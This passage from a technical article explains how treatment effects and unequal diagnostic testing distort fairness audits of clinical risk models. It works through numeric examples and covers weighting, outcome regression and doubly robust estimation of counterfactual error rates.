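| Flagged, among all patients in need | 344 of 400 (86%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Flagged, among patients not in need | 96 of 600 (16%) | 212 of 800 (27%) |

The unfair model again passes the audit, but this time the less-treated group is worse off. The model misses slightly more of that group's patients in need and flags far more of its patients who need nothing. An auditor who knows only that treatment rates differ therefore cannot tell which group the model serves worse.

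Simulations of clinical models support the idea that targeted treatment makes a model look worse than it is. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues used simulated sets of 1,000 patients to test a model that predicts risk without treatment. Half of the patients in each set got a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. The researchers measured the c-index, the chance that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not.

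The model's c-index was 0.67 when nobody was treated and 0.66 when treatment was random. It fell to 0.63 when high-risk patients were more likely to be treated, and to 0.59 when the treatment also worked better for them. The same model had a lower c-index because treatment prevented the events that the model predicted best.

Even when treatment is random, the error may not be small. Chen and colleagues studied randomized trials and derived the error that results from averaging a model's c-index, which they call the AUROC, across the treated and untreated arms. The error depends on how good the model is and on how its ranking of patients relates to the treatment's effect on each of them. Treatment pushes the measured c-index down when it lowers risk most among high-scored patients, and up when it lowers risk most among low-scored patients. They did not compare patient groups, but the result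 applies within each group. If the visits mainly help high-scored patients in one group and low-scored patients in the other, the two groups' measured c-indexes can be wrong in opposite directions.

### How a fair model fails

Unequal treatment can also make a fair model look unfair. Suppose the model flags 80% of the patients in need and 10% of the others in both groups, so it works equally well for both. Suppose also that among patients in need, the flag is unrelated to whether they are treated or whether treatment works. With the need rates, opportunity rates and intervention strength from the first table, the recorded true positive rate is correct, at 80% in both groups.

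The recorded false positive rate differs between the groups. In Group 1, the model flags 60 of the 600 patients who never needed help and 96 of the 120 whom the visits saved. The auditor counts all 156 as false positives among 720 patients, a rate of 22%. In Group 2, the same calculation gives 80 + 32 = 112 of 840, or 13%. The auditor would report that the model wrongly flags Group 1 patients far more often. Coston and colleagues give an extreme example of this error, a classroom in which only boys could attend tutoring.

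Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, help explain why such a gap is easy to misread. In only one of the situations they considered would the best possible model necessarily have equal error rates across groups. In that situation, patients with the same outcome look alike in every group and the model does not use group membership, although the outcome may be more common in one group.

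Treatment can break this condition. In the example above, patients with the same untreated outcome may look alike in both groups, but patients with the same recorded outcome do not, because saved patients make up 17% of those without a recorded readmission in Group 1 and only 5% in Group 2. The result of Pfohl and colleagues also applies to the corrected rates, so a gap that remains after correction does not prove that the model is bad, as the statin example showed.

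Calibration checks are even more prone to false alarms than error rates. In Pajouheshnia and colleagues' simulations, the model appeared to overestimate risk in every treatment pattern, including random treatment, where recorded events were 79% of the number predicted. Two scenarios used a treatment that cut the odds of the outcome by 70% and differed only in how many patients got it. Recorded events were 80% of the number predicted when 25% of patients were treated, and 49% when 75% were treated. The c-index was nearly the same in both, at 0.62 and 0.61.

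If two patient groups differed in this way, a model that predicts untreated risk equally well for both would show a large disparity in calibration but almost none in the c-index. Neher and Wolfson raise the same problem when they warn about subgroups that systematically get effective treatment.

### When to trust a pass on recorded outcomes

The examples so far rely on chosen numbers. Coston and colleagues proved three more general theorems, one each for outcome rates, predictive parity and equalized odds. In each case, equality on recorded outcomes carries over to untreated outcomes if and only if the effects of treatment balance out exactly between the groups.

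In the set-up of Mishler and colleagues, any model with some ability to predict the recorded outcome has equal counterfactual error rates only if o × z is the same in both groups. The general balance condition also involves how often patients would have the outcome with treatment, and how treatment relates to the flag.

Because the exact condition is hard to interpret, Coston and colleagues also give simpler conditions that are enough to guarantee it. For equalized odds, all of the following must hold:

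- The recorded outcome is equally common in every group, and so is the untreated outcome.
- Among patients with the same flag and the same untreated outcome, every group has the same chance of treatment.
- The outcome under treatment, the flag and the treatment decision follow the same joint pattern in every group.

Probably few hospitals, if any, meet all of these conditions. The first fails for any disease that is more common in one group, and that difference is often why the hospital wanted a fairness audit. The second fails if clinicians treat one group more readily than another at the same risk. Coston and colleagues say research has found such differences by race in child welfare and criminal justice. Even if clinicians treat everyone alike, the third fails when patients in one group do worse under treatment.

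Predictive parity does not require equal outcome rates, but its simpler conditions are hard to meet. They require that, among patients with the same flag and the same potential outcomes, group membership gives no further information about who gets treated. This is unlikely where treatment is biased, because developers train models to predict outcomes, not treatment decisions.

The simpler conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One example is the earlier case in which o and z differed but their product did not, since the need rates can differ there too. Coston and colleagues accept that such cancellation is possible but see no reason to expect it. This is a good reason not to treat a pass on recorded outcomes as proof of fairness, but a weaker reason to think that any particular pass is wrong by an amount that matters. The theorems concern exact equality, so a model can violate the balance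 condition and still have counterfactual error rates that differ by less than a percentage point.

The theorems hold even if clinicians acted on information missing from the record, so an auditor cannot dismiss them by pointing to incomplete data.

### A simulation and a child-welfare hotline

Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases to see how large the distortion could be. They created two groups with the same untreated risk, and a treatment that cut everyone's risk by 90%. Higher-risk cases were more likely to be treated, and at equal risk, members of one group were more likely to be treated than members of the other. In the first group, 71% got the treatment, compared with 40% in the second. Without treatment, 40% of all cases would have had the bad outcome, but only 17% had it in the recorded data.

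In a simulation, one model learned to predict recorded outcomes and another learned to predict the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. The first model looked better when measured against recorded outcomes, so an auditor using them would have recommended it. But the second was better when measured against the true untreated outcomes, which the simulation provides.

The fairness comparison used error rates that need no cutoff. The false negative rate, for example, is the average of 1 minus the score among cases with the outcome. For the model trained on untreated outcomes, the actual false negative rate was 0.50 in both groups. Measured against recorded outcomes, it was 0.58 in the more-treated group and 0.56 in the other. The false positive rate rose from 0.33 to 0.39 in both. The audit therefore made the model look worse than it was, and slightly more so for the more-treated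 group. This is the expected direction when treatment goes to the highest-risk cases.

The gap is smaller than the theorems might suggest. The groups' treatment rates differed by 31 percentage points, but their recorded false negative rates differed by only 2. In the three other settings that Coston and colleagues report, the difference was 1 or 2 points. An auditor with a tolerance of 5 points would have correctly passed the model. Adjusting the scores to equalize the recorded rates was the larger danger in this simulation, because it created a real disparity. Neher and Wolfson's 2026 simulations use the same treatment effect and strength of preference for one group, so they do not show how the distortion varies across more realistic patterns of care.

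The evidence from real cases is not clinical. It comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a model of untreated risk seemed poorly calibrated by race. This was a false alarm that disappeared when Coston and colleagues corrected for the effects of investigations. They also trained a model on recorded outcomes. The same correction, which combines weighting with predicted outcomes, showed that this second model underestimated risk for both Black and white cases.

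Coston and colleagues also checked the correction against social workers' later decisions, assuming that social workers judge risk competently. On that assumption, scores should be highest for children whom the county placed outside the home and lowest for calls it did not investigate. The scores from the model of untreated risk followed this order, but the model trained on recorded outcomes gave more high scores to uninvestigated calls than to any other category.

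If the county had used the scores to choose which half of the calls to investigate, the model trained on recorded outcomes would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, while the other model would have screened out 27%. This supports the claim that investigations had distorted the record, but it is weak evidence about fairness. If social workers judge Black families more harshly, a model's scores could match their decisions because they reflect the same bias.

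There is also weak evidence of the opposite problem in the hotline data, even though the recorded true and false positive rates were balanced. Mishler and colleagues later trained their own model on the same data and flagged the riskiest 25% of cases. After correction for investigations, its false positive rates differed by about 2 percentage points between Black and white cases, and its false negative rates by about 9. They describe these differences as small and unsurprising, given the similar re-referral rates of 24% for Black cases and 27% for white cases. Many auditors would not accept a 9-point difference in false negative rates, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 17 points. The balanced recorded rates and the corrected gap also come from different models, so the two papers do not establish that an unfair model passed.

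## Estimating error rates as if nobody had been treated

An auditor cannot observe what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment, but can estimate the error rates the hospital would have recorded if nobody had been treated. The most direct method uses the outcomes of untreated patients and gives more weight to those who resemble treated patients. The auditor needs to know why some patients were treated and others were not, but not how well the treatment works.

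### Defining the treatment and what drove it

The auditor first defines what counts as treatment and when it has to start. For the readmission model, defining D = 1 as a nursing visit at any time in the 30 days after discharge would bias the audit. A patient who is readmitted on day 3 has had little time to get a visit and will usually count as untreated, while a patient who stays home for the whole month has had many chances to get one. The readmission rate among untreated patients would therefore be inflated even if the visits had no effect.

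Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend avoiding it by starting eligibility, treatment assignment and follow-up at the time of the decision. D = 1 would then mean that staff had arranged nursing visits by discharge, and the audit would cover only patients for whom visits were possible.

Next, the auditor lists everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome the patient would have had without treatment. For nursing visits, the list might include the diagnosis, earlier admissions, whether the patient lives alone, and the model's own flag. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that records may not show whether a clinician used a model or how the clinician responded to it. The auditor can still include the flag, because every patient with a score has one.

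The variables an analyst needs to correct for treatment decisions can far outnumber the inputs that the risk model uses at the bedside. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, treat these as two separate sets. They also prove that the correction works even when the model under evaluation is wrong. This property is necessary for an audit, whose purpose is to find out whether the model is wrong.

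The adjustment variables should not include anything that the treatment may have changed. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from a UK study of more than 17 million adults, in which smokers appeared less likely than nonsmokers to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the analysis adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding policies. In the readmission audit, adjusting for a medication problem that a nurse discovers on the first visit would be a similar mistake.

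### Weighting the untreated patients

The auditor then models the propensity score, which is the probability of treatment given the patient's group, the listed characteristics (X) and the flag:

π = P(D = 1 | A, X, S)

An untreated patient with a propensity score of 0.75 had a one in four chance of going untreated. For every such patient, there are about three similar patients who got the treatment, so the auditor counts this patient four times. In general, each untreated patient gets the weight

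w = 1 / (1 − π)

and treated patients get no weight at all. Wastvedt and colleagues estimate the two error rates in each group by adding up these weights over its untreated patients:

- cFPR = Σ w × S × (1 − Y) / Σ w × (1 − Y)
- cFNR = Σ w × (1 − S) × Y / Σ w × Y

In the invented example below, the model flags all the high-risk patients in each group and none of the low-risk ones. The treatment always prevents the bad outcome, so every recorded bad outcome occurred in an untreated patient.

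| | Group 1, flagged | Group 1, not flagged | Group 2, flagged | Group 2, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Risk without treatment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share treated | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Untreated patients | 125 | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| Recorded bad outcomes | 50 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Weight | 4 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Weighted bad outcomes | 200 | 50 | 200 | 100 |

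This model would pass an audit against recorded outcomes. The recorded false negative rate is 44.4% in both groups (40 of 90 in Group 1 and 80 of 180 in Group 2). The recorded false positive rate is 49.5% in Group 1 (450 of 910) and 48.8% in Group 2 (400 of 820).

After the weights add back the patients whom the treatment saved, the model misses 50 of the 250 patients in need in Group 1 (20%) and 100 of the 300 in Group 2 (33%). It performs better than the recorded rates suggest in both groups, because clinicians mostly treated flagged patients, but the difference is much larger in Group 1. The corrected false positive rates are 40% in Group 1 (300 of 750) and 43% in Group 2 (300 of 700).

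### Why leaving out treated patients does not help

A seemingly simpler approach is to drop the treated patients and calculate ordinary error rates for the rest, since their recorded outcomes are their untreated outcomes. The next table shows the results for the same example.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, all recorded outcomes | 44% | 44% |
| False negative rate, untreated patients only | 44% | 44% |
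| False negative rate, weighted | 20% | 33% |
| False positive rate, all recorded outcomes | 49% | 49% |
| False positive rate, untreated patients only | 17% | 32% |
| False positive rate, weighted | 40% | 43% |

Dropping treated patients leaves the false negative rates unchanged, because no treated patient had a bad outcome. It also creates a 15-point gap in false positive rates, when the real gap is 3 points. Although the remaining patients' outcomes are correct, dropping the others distorts the mix of flagged and unflagged patients. In Group 1, only 125 of the 500 flagged patients remain, compared with 400 of the 500 unflagged patients.

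Coston and colleagues found that evaluating models only on untreated cases can also hide poor performance. In the Allegheny County hotline data, their model of recorded outcomes and their model of untreated risk performed about equally well on calls that the county had not investigated. When the researchers assessed all calls and corrected for investigations, the model of untreated risk was clearly better, because the model of recorded outcomes did badly on investigated families. A family with a recorded history of abuse is more likely to be investigated, and that history also gives a model more information, so accuracy in one group of families is a poor guide to accuracy in the other.

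The shortcut works if chance alone determined who got the treatment. A hospital that assigned nursing visits by lottery could audit its model on the patients who weren't selected, provided patients kept to their assignments.

Giving the risk model the treatment as an extra input does not fully solve the problem either. In simulations by Coston and colleagues, a model with this input predicted untreated risk less well than one trained for that purpose. When the treatment was very effective, the model with the extra input severely underestimated the untreated risk of treated patients, presumably because it predicted their risk with the treatment.

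A user could instead enter "no treatment" for every patient. This fails if the model omits a variable that influenced who was treated. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the predicted risk is 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers it to 11%. The drugs probably don't cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Training the model only on people who don't take the drugs would again give about 11%.

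Ordinary validation can even favor a model with this flaw. In *ipeval*, the guide to an R package for checking such predictions, van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven simulate a treatment that lowers risk but goes mostly to sicker patients. A naive model that doesn't account for sickness predicts that treatment raises risk. Yet on 10,000 simulated patients with their recorded outcomes, it has a c-index of 0.764, compared with 0.739 for a model that corrects for sickness. When the patients are weighted to represent a population in which nobody is treated, both models have a c-index of 0.755, but there are 25% more bad outcomes than the naive model predicts and only 1% more than the corrected model predicts.

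### Three assumptions

The weighted estimates are correct, apart from sampling error, if the propensity scores are correct and three further assumptions hold, each of which can fail in ordinary clinical practice.

*Consistency* means that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the patient received. This allows the auditor to use Y in place of Y0 for untreated patients. The assumption fails if one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome. For example, an antiviral drug that makes one patient less infectious may also protect an untreated spouse. The assumption also fails if "untreated" covers different things. Suppose some insurers send their own nurses, whose visits do not appear in the hospital's records. Some patients with D = 0 are then getting the treatment, and if one group has such insurance more often, the audit will understate that group's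 need. Boyer and colleagues warn that such hidden variation is especially likely in health records, where no one collected the treatment data for a particular comparison.

*Positivity* means that every kind of patient in the audit has some chance of going untreated, so π is always below 1. A rule that requires treatment for some kinds of patients breaks this assumption. If a hospital sends nurses to every patient with a LACE score above 10, it has no untreated patients above that score to weight, however large its database. Kinds of patients who never get the treatment cause no difficulty here, because they have a propensity score of 0 and a weight of 1.

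*Ignorability* means that among patients with the same group, recorded characteristics and flag, treatment is unrelated to the untreated outcome:

D ⊥ Y0 | A, X, S

It fails when clinicians act on something the record omits. Suppose half the flagged patients in Group 1 are frail, with an untreated risk of 0.6, and the other half have an untreated risk of 0.2. Nurses visit 90% of the frail patients and 60% of the others, but no one records frailty. The overall risk and the share treated are the same as in the table, but only 25 of the 125 untreated patients are now frail, so the untreated patients have 35 bad outcomes instead of 50. The estimated cFNR for Group 1 rises from 20% to 26% (50 of 190), which makes the gap between the groups look about half its true size.

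Auditors cannot test ignorability with the audit data alone, so they have to justify it from knowledge of how clinicians decide. Coston and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for the child-welfare hotline because the data include most of what call screeners see. Mishler and colleagues add that it may be plausible even with few recorded characteristics if the flag itself largely determines who gets treated. But the more closely staff follow the flag, the fewer untreated flagged patients there are to learn from. Neher and Wolfson advise caution wherever treatment may depend on unrecorded clinical judgment or patients' preferences, as in most hospital care. An auditor who doubts the assumption can report bounds on the error rates instead of single numbers.

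### Checking overlap

Positivity is the easiest of the three assumptions to check. In each group, the auditor compares the propensity scores of treated and untreated patients and looks for ranges with many treated patients but few or no untreated ones. Estimates can become unstable well before a propensity score reaches 1. An untreated patient with a score of 0.98 is weighted as 50 patients, so one readmission can shift the group's estimated error rate.

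The auditor should also check that the weighted untreated patients resemble the whole group in age, diagnoses and the other listed characteristics, as they should if the weights work. Wastvedt and colleagues used both checks to choose a propensity model for their audit of a COVID-19 risk score. They chose a standard regression model because it gave better overlap and a closer match than a random forest, which is a machine-learning model. The weights are meant to make the untreated patients comparable to the whole group, so a propensity model that predicts treatment more accurately is not necessarily the better choice.

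They then excluded 19 patients with propensity scores above 0.7, because these patients would very likely get the treatment whatever their risk score. Coston and colleagues also allow analysts to filter out cases where the treatment decision is nearly certain, because a clinician who already knows what to do does not need a risk score.

This reasoning is sound for a patient whose treatment is never in question, but a fixed cutoff can seriously distort the estimates. In the worked example, the flagged patients in Group 1 have a propensity score of 0.75. Excluding everyone above 0.7 would remove all 500 of them and leave only unflagged patients, so the estimated cFNR would be 100%. The results also no longer apply to the excluded patients, who may be the ones the hospital most needs to know about if it intends to replace its old treatment rule with the model.

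### Regression and doubly robust estimates

Instead of modeling who gets treated, the auditor can model the outcome. In *outcome regression*, the auditor uses untreated patients to fit a model of the untreated outcome, and then predicts it for everyone, including treated patients. Write m for the predicted untreated risk:

m = E(Y | A, X, S, D = 0)

Mishler and colleagues show that, under the same three assumptions, the error rates in a group are

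- cFPR = Σ S × (1 − m) / Σ (1 − m)
- cFNR = Σ (1 − S) × m / Σ m

where the sums now include treated and untreated patients. In the worked example, m is 0.4 for flagged and 0.1 for unflagged patients in Group 1, so the cFNR is again 50 of 250. The weakness of this method is that a regression will produce predictions for treated patients even when no untreated patients resemble them. Weighting at least gives a warning, in the form of very large weights.

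A *doubly robust* estimate uses both models. It starts with the predicted risk and corrects it using the errors that the outcome model makes on untreated patients:

φ = m + (1 − D) × (Y − m) / (1 − π)

The auditor then replaces m with φ in the two formulas above. Suppose a crude outcome model predicts a 20% risk for everyone in Group 1. Used alone, it gives 100 patients in need among the flagged and 100 among the unflagged, for a cFNR of 50%. But the model predicts 25 bad outcomes among the 125 untreated flagged patients, and 50 were recorded. Multiplying the extra 25 by the weight of 4 adds 100 patients in need. Among the 400 untreated unflagged patients, the model predicts 80 bad outcomes, and 40 were recorded. Multiplying the shortfall of 40 by the weight of 1.25 removes 50 patients in need. The corrected totals are 200 flagged and 50 unflagged patients in need, which gives the correct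 cFNR of 20%.

Likewise, a wrong propensity model does no harm if the outcome model is right, because the outcome model's errors then average out to zero in each set of similar patients. An auditor therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. The estimate can still be biased if both are wrong, or if the data lack a variable that influenced treatment.

Coston and colleagues and Mishler and colleagues both prefer doubly robust estimation. Besides needing only one of its two models to be right, it helps when the auditor uses flexible machine-learning models, which need a lot of data to become accurate. The error that the two models cause depends on the product of their individual errors. If each model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of patients, the product shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is generally the fastest rate possible. To get this benefit,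 Mishler and colleagues use cross-fitting, which means they fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the error rates on another, then swap the parts and average the results.

Wastvedt and colleagues prefer weighting because it needs one model instead of two, and the auditor can reuse the same weights for several outcomes. They also argue that clinicians often base treatment on well-known combinations of variables, while outcomes depend on complex biology that is hard to model. If the outcome model is wrong, a doubly robust estimate depends on the propensity model just as much as weighting does. A doubly robust estimate of an error rate can also be below 0% or above 100%, because φ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, an untreated patient with m = 0.4, π = 0.75 and no bad outcome has a φ of −1.2. Wastvedt and colleagues provide a doubly robust version that keeps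 the estimate between 0% and 100%.

Boyer and colleagues suggest that weighting may be better when analysts know how treatment was assigned or when the outcome is very rare, and that regression may be better when analysts understand the outcome well. They recommend the doubly robust estimate when analysts use machine learning, because the treatment and outcome models are both often hard to get right.

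A treatment rule strict enough to be well known may leave few untreated patients on one side of it, which weakens the case for weighting when the rule is known. Weighting is most attractive where the hospital has clear criteria but staff often depart from them for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a shortage of nurses. In other cases, the doubly robust estimate is the safer default for large groups. An auditor who has built both models can also calculate all three estimates with little extra work. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one model is wrong.

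The outcome model should also be separate from the score under audit. In Coston and colleagues' formulas, m comes from their model of untreated risk, which is also one of the models they evaluated, so errors in that model could show up only through the weighted correction. Their finding that the model was well calibrated for Black and white families therefore depends more on the propensity model than the term "doubly robust" suggests.

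### How the estimates perform in simulations

Wastvedt and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated patients in four groups, formed by two protected characteristics, with 6% of patients in the smallest group. They trained a risk model on 1,000 patients and used 50,000 more to measure its true error rates. They then estimated the gaps between groups in samples of 1,000 to 9,000 patients, drawing 500 samples for each setting. They compared outcome regression with three kinds of weighting. One estimated propensity scores with a standard regression model, another used a mix of regression and machine learning, and the third used the true scores.

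All four methods became more precise as the samples grew. When the groups' true error rates differed substantially, every method estimated the average gap about correctly, even with 1,000 patients. When the true rates were nearly equal, every method overstated the gap in small samples, because the researchers averaged the absolute differences between groups and random errors in either direction made that average larger. A fair model can therefore look unfair in a small audit, even after a perfect correction for treatment.

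Outcome regression was slightly more precise than weighting in these tests, but it had an unrealistic advantage because its form matched the way the researchers had generated the data. In Coston and colleagues' main simulation, both models also had the correct form, so weighting and regression would have given the right answer in large samples too. Their result supports correcting for treatment, but it does not show that the doubly robust method beats the alternatives.

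Wastvedt and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to what an auditor faces. They generated treatment decisions from four patient characteristics but gave the propensity model only distorted versions of them, such as the exponential of one and the cube of an expression combining two. This biased the estimated error rates for individual groups. The biases happened to cancel out when the researchers combined the groups into a summary measure of unfairness, but they warn that this will not happen in general. An auditor should look at each group's rates, because the summary can look plausible even when every group's rates are wrong.

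### Treatments that start later or continue for years

The method so far treats D as a single decision, as when nursing visits are arranged at discharge. It does not suit a ten-year risk score for statins, because patients can start the drug at any time. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, adapt weighting to this problem. To estimate performance under no treatment, they follow each initially untreated patient only until that patient starts the drug, then give more weight to similar patients who remain untreated.

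Estimating these error rates requires enough patients to stay untreated for the whole period (*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, 2026). If 5% of the remaining untreated patients start a statin each year, about 60% are still untreated after ten years, but at 15% a year only about 20% are. An audit may therefore be possible for one group but not for another whose doctors prescribe more readily.

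The 2026 paper offers an alternative that uses an outside estimate of the treatment's effect, for example from a trial, to work out when treated patients would have had the bad outcome without treatment. The analyst compares the model's predictions with these constructed outcomes, then repeats the check with effects 10% or 20% smaller and larger. This method makes use of treated patients but loses the main advantage of weighting, which needs no estimate of the effect. It is especially risky for a fairness audit because if the treatment works less well in one group than in the trial, the constructed outcomes will exaggerate that group's untreated risk, and the audit will report errors that the model did not make.

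These checks are still uncommon. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted risk under specified treatments, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed. Software now makes the basic calculation easier. The *ipeval* package handles a single treatment decision and prints the assumptions beside the results. Its standard measures are the c-index, calibration and overall prediction error. They don't include false positive and false negative rates by group, for which Wastvedt and colleagues have released R code.

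An auditor should check what any such tool estimates. FairLogue, the toolkit by Souligne and Subbian, defines cFPR and cFNR as Wastvedt and colleagues do. But its documentation describes the result as a different quantity, the change in predictions if patients were randomly assigned to other demographic groups while their treatment stayed the same.

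## Unequal testing and missing records

The weighting methods assume that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is correct. This is reasonable for deaths in hospital, which staff record regardless of testing, but less so for a disease such as sepsis, which is usually recorded only if a clinician orders the tests that would reveal it. Researchers call outcomes *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) compares the problem to lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Tested patients may differ from untested ones both in their recorded symptoms and in things only the doctor noticed, such as how sick they looked.

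An analyst can drop untested patients or count them as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, report that the developers of many models of sepsis and hospital-acquired infections count them as healthy. They usually justify this by pointing out that a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to untested patients.

### Equal error rates among confirmed cases

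In this invented example, each group has 400 patients with a disease. Each patient's record shows whether their symptoms are typical or atypical. In both groups, the model flags 90% of typical cases and 30% of atypical cases. Doctors use a test that is always right. In Group 1, they test 75% of all cases. In Group 2, they test 75% of typical cases but only 12.5% of atypical ones.

| | Group 1, typical | Group 1, atypical | Group 2, typical | Group 2, atypical |
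|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 320 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Flagged by the model | 288 | 24 | 144 | 72 |
| Share tested | 75% | 75% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Confirmed cases | 240 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Flagged, among confirmed cases | 216 | 18 | 108 | 9 |

An auditor who looks only at confirmed cases finds that the model flagged 234 of 300 patients in Group 1 and 117 of 150 in Group 2, a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 78% in both groups. But among all patients with the disease, confirmed or not, the model flagged 312 of 400 in Group 1 (78%) and 216 of 400 in Group 2 (54%).

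False positive rates do not reveal the problem either. Suppose each group also has 600 patients without the disease, and the model flags 60 of them. If the analyst counts untested patients as healthy, every undiagnosed case that the model flagged is recorded as a false positive. The recorded false positive rate is 20% in Group 1 (138 of 700) and 19% in Group 2 (159 of 850), while the true rate is 10% in both groups. The model nearly satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes but not on the true outcomes.

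The formula for the effect of treatment on an audit also works here. If u is the share of cases that nobody tested and q is the share of those cases that the model flagged, then

true sensitivity = TPR − (TPR − q) × u

In Group 1, a quarter of the cases went untested, but the model flagged 78% of them, the same as among confirmed cases, so the measured rate has no error. In Group 2, 62.5% went untested, and the model flagged only 40% of those. A low testing rate therefore does not distort this measure if the tested cases resemble the untested ones. If doctors had tested 37.5% of all Group 2 cases regardless of symptoms, they would still have confirmed 150, but the model would have flagged 81 of them, giving the correct 54%.

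### Training on the diagnoses and auditing against them

A model trained on recorded diagnoses can underestimate risk in a group that doctors test less. Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which clinicians follow the model's low scores and test that group even less.

The audit is a separate source of harm. A hospital that measures sensitivity against its own diagnoses leaves out every case that both the model and the doctors missed, even if developers trained the model on complete data. A hospital can detect the effects of biased training by auditing the model on patients who all had the test, for example in a screening study.

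The two problems reinforce each other when the same records are used to train and audit a model. In the example, a model that predicted the recorded diagnoses perfectly would flag exactly the 300 confirmed cases in Group 1 and the 150 in Group 2. Measured against those records, its error rates would be zero in both groups, but its true sensitivity would be 75% in Group 1 and 37.5% in Group 2.

The audit can become meaningless once a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test. If only flagged patients are tested, every confirmed case has a flag. Comparing true positive rates then reveals nothing, because the rate among confirmed cases is 100% in every group, however many cases the model missed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyzes this situation in lending and proves that equal performance among people with known outcomes does not guarantee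 equal performance overall.

### When undertesting makes a model unequal

Chang and colleagues distinguish between two patterns of testing. *Disparate censorship* means that doctors test one group more often than another overall. *Undertesting* means that they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Write T = 1 for a tested patient and r for the patient's risk of disease given the recorded characteristics. Group 2 is undertested relative to Group 1 if

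∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, Group 1) − P(T = 1 | r, Group 2)) dr > 0

A group with more disease can be undertested even if both groups have the same overall testing rate, and a healthier group may get fewer tests only because fewer of its patients need one. The formula counts only shortfalls, so each group can be undertested relative to the other at different levels of risk. If the extra tests in one group go only to patients without the disease, the shortfall in the other group causes no missed diagnoses.

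Chang and colleagues then asked when undertesting would make a model trained on the resulting diagnoses rank patients better in one group than in another. They measured the c-index within each group. They also used a cross-group version, the chance that the model ranks a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other. Their theory covers three settings:

- *The groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same characteristics carry the same risk.* Undertesting causes no gap in the long run, because the model can't tell the groups apart. It may rank patients badly, but it does so equally in both groups.
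- *One group has more patients with high-risk characteristics, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk.* There is no gap in the long run if doctors miss no cases, or if they apply the stricter testing cutoff to the lower-risk group.
- *The groups have the same mix of characteristics, but the characteristics carry different risks.* For example, the symptoms that best indicate heart disease may differ between women and men. There is no gap in the long run if doctors in effect rank patients correctly by risk within each group, even if they use a different cutoff for each group.

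The results for the last two settings require strong assumptions. The recorded characteristics must fully determine who has the disease, and doctors must test everyone above a cutoff and a small random share of the rest. For the second setting, risk scores must also be normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. In the invented example, doctors overlook atypical cases in Group 2, so their testing does not follow true risk.

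The researchers tested the theory by training models on 2,000 simulated patients with ten characteristics and evaluating them on 20,000 more. They repeated this 100 times. They compared the models' rankings with true disease status, which is known in a simulation. The results therefore measure the harm from training on incomplete diagnoses, but do not show whether an audit against those diagnoses would have detected it.

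When one group had higher-risk characteristics and doctors tested every case, the two groups' c-indexes differed by less than 0.01. As testing of the high-risk group became stricter, this difference grew to 0.05, and the difference between the two cross-group measures grew from 0.04 to 0.17. Equally strict testing of the low-risk group had little effect, with the c-indexes differing by at most 0.01 and the cross-group measures by 0.04 to 0.06.

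The high-risk group had many more cases to miss. At the strictest cutoff, 68% of its patients were mislabeled, compared with 26% of low-risk patients when the same cutoff was applied to them. Every mislabeled patient was sick but recorded as healthy, so more than two-thirds of the high-risk group must have had the disease. Few clinical models are used on groups where disease is this common, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to what a hospital should expect.

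At the strictest cutoff for the high-risk group, the model ranked patients better in that undertested group (c-index 0.90) than in the low-risk group (0.85), where doctors had tested every case. This is probably because the model learned from the high-risk group's missing diagnoses to treat patients at moderately high risk as healthy, and most cases in the low-risk group were in that range. One group's missing diagnoses can therefore worsen a model's ranking of patients in another group whose own records are complete.

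In the third setting, the researchers rotated the boundary between sick and healthy patients in one group. The largest rotation involving four of the ten characteristics produced a gap between the c-indexes of 0.13 even at the most lenient testing cutoff, and 0.27 at the strictest. At the strictest cutoff, the gap was 0.14 even without rotation. In theory, this gap disappears as the data grow, but a training set of 2,000 patients was apparently too small for that guarantee to apply.

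### Testing rates in a real hospital

Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a public Boston hospital dataset widely used in clinical machine-learning research. They counted how many of 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients included each of nine common tests. The chest X-ray figures cover only 2011 to 2016.

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
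|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Blood count with white-cell breakdown | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
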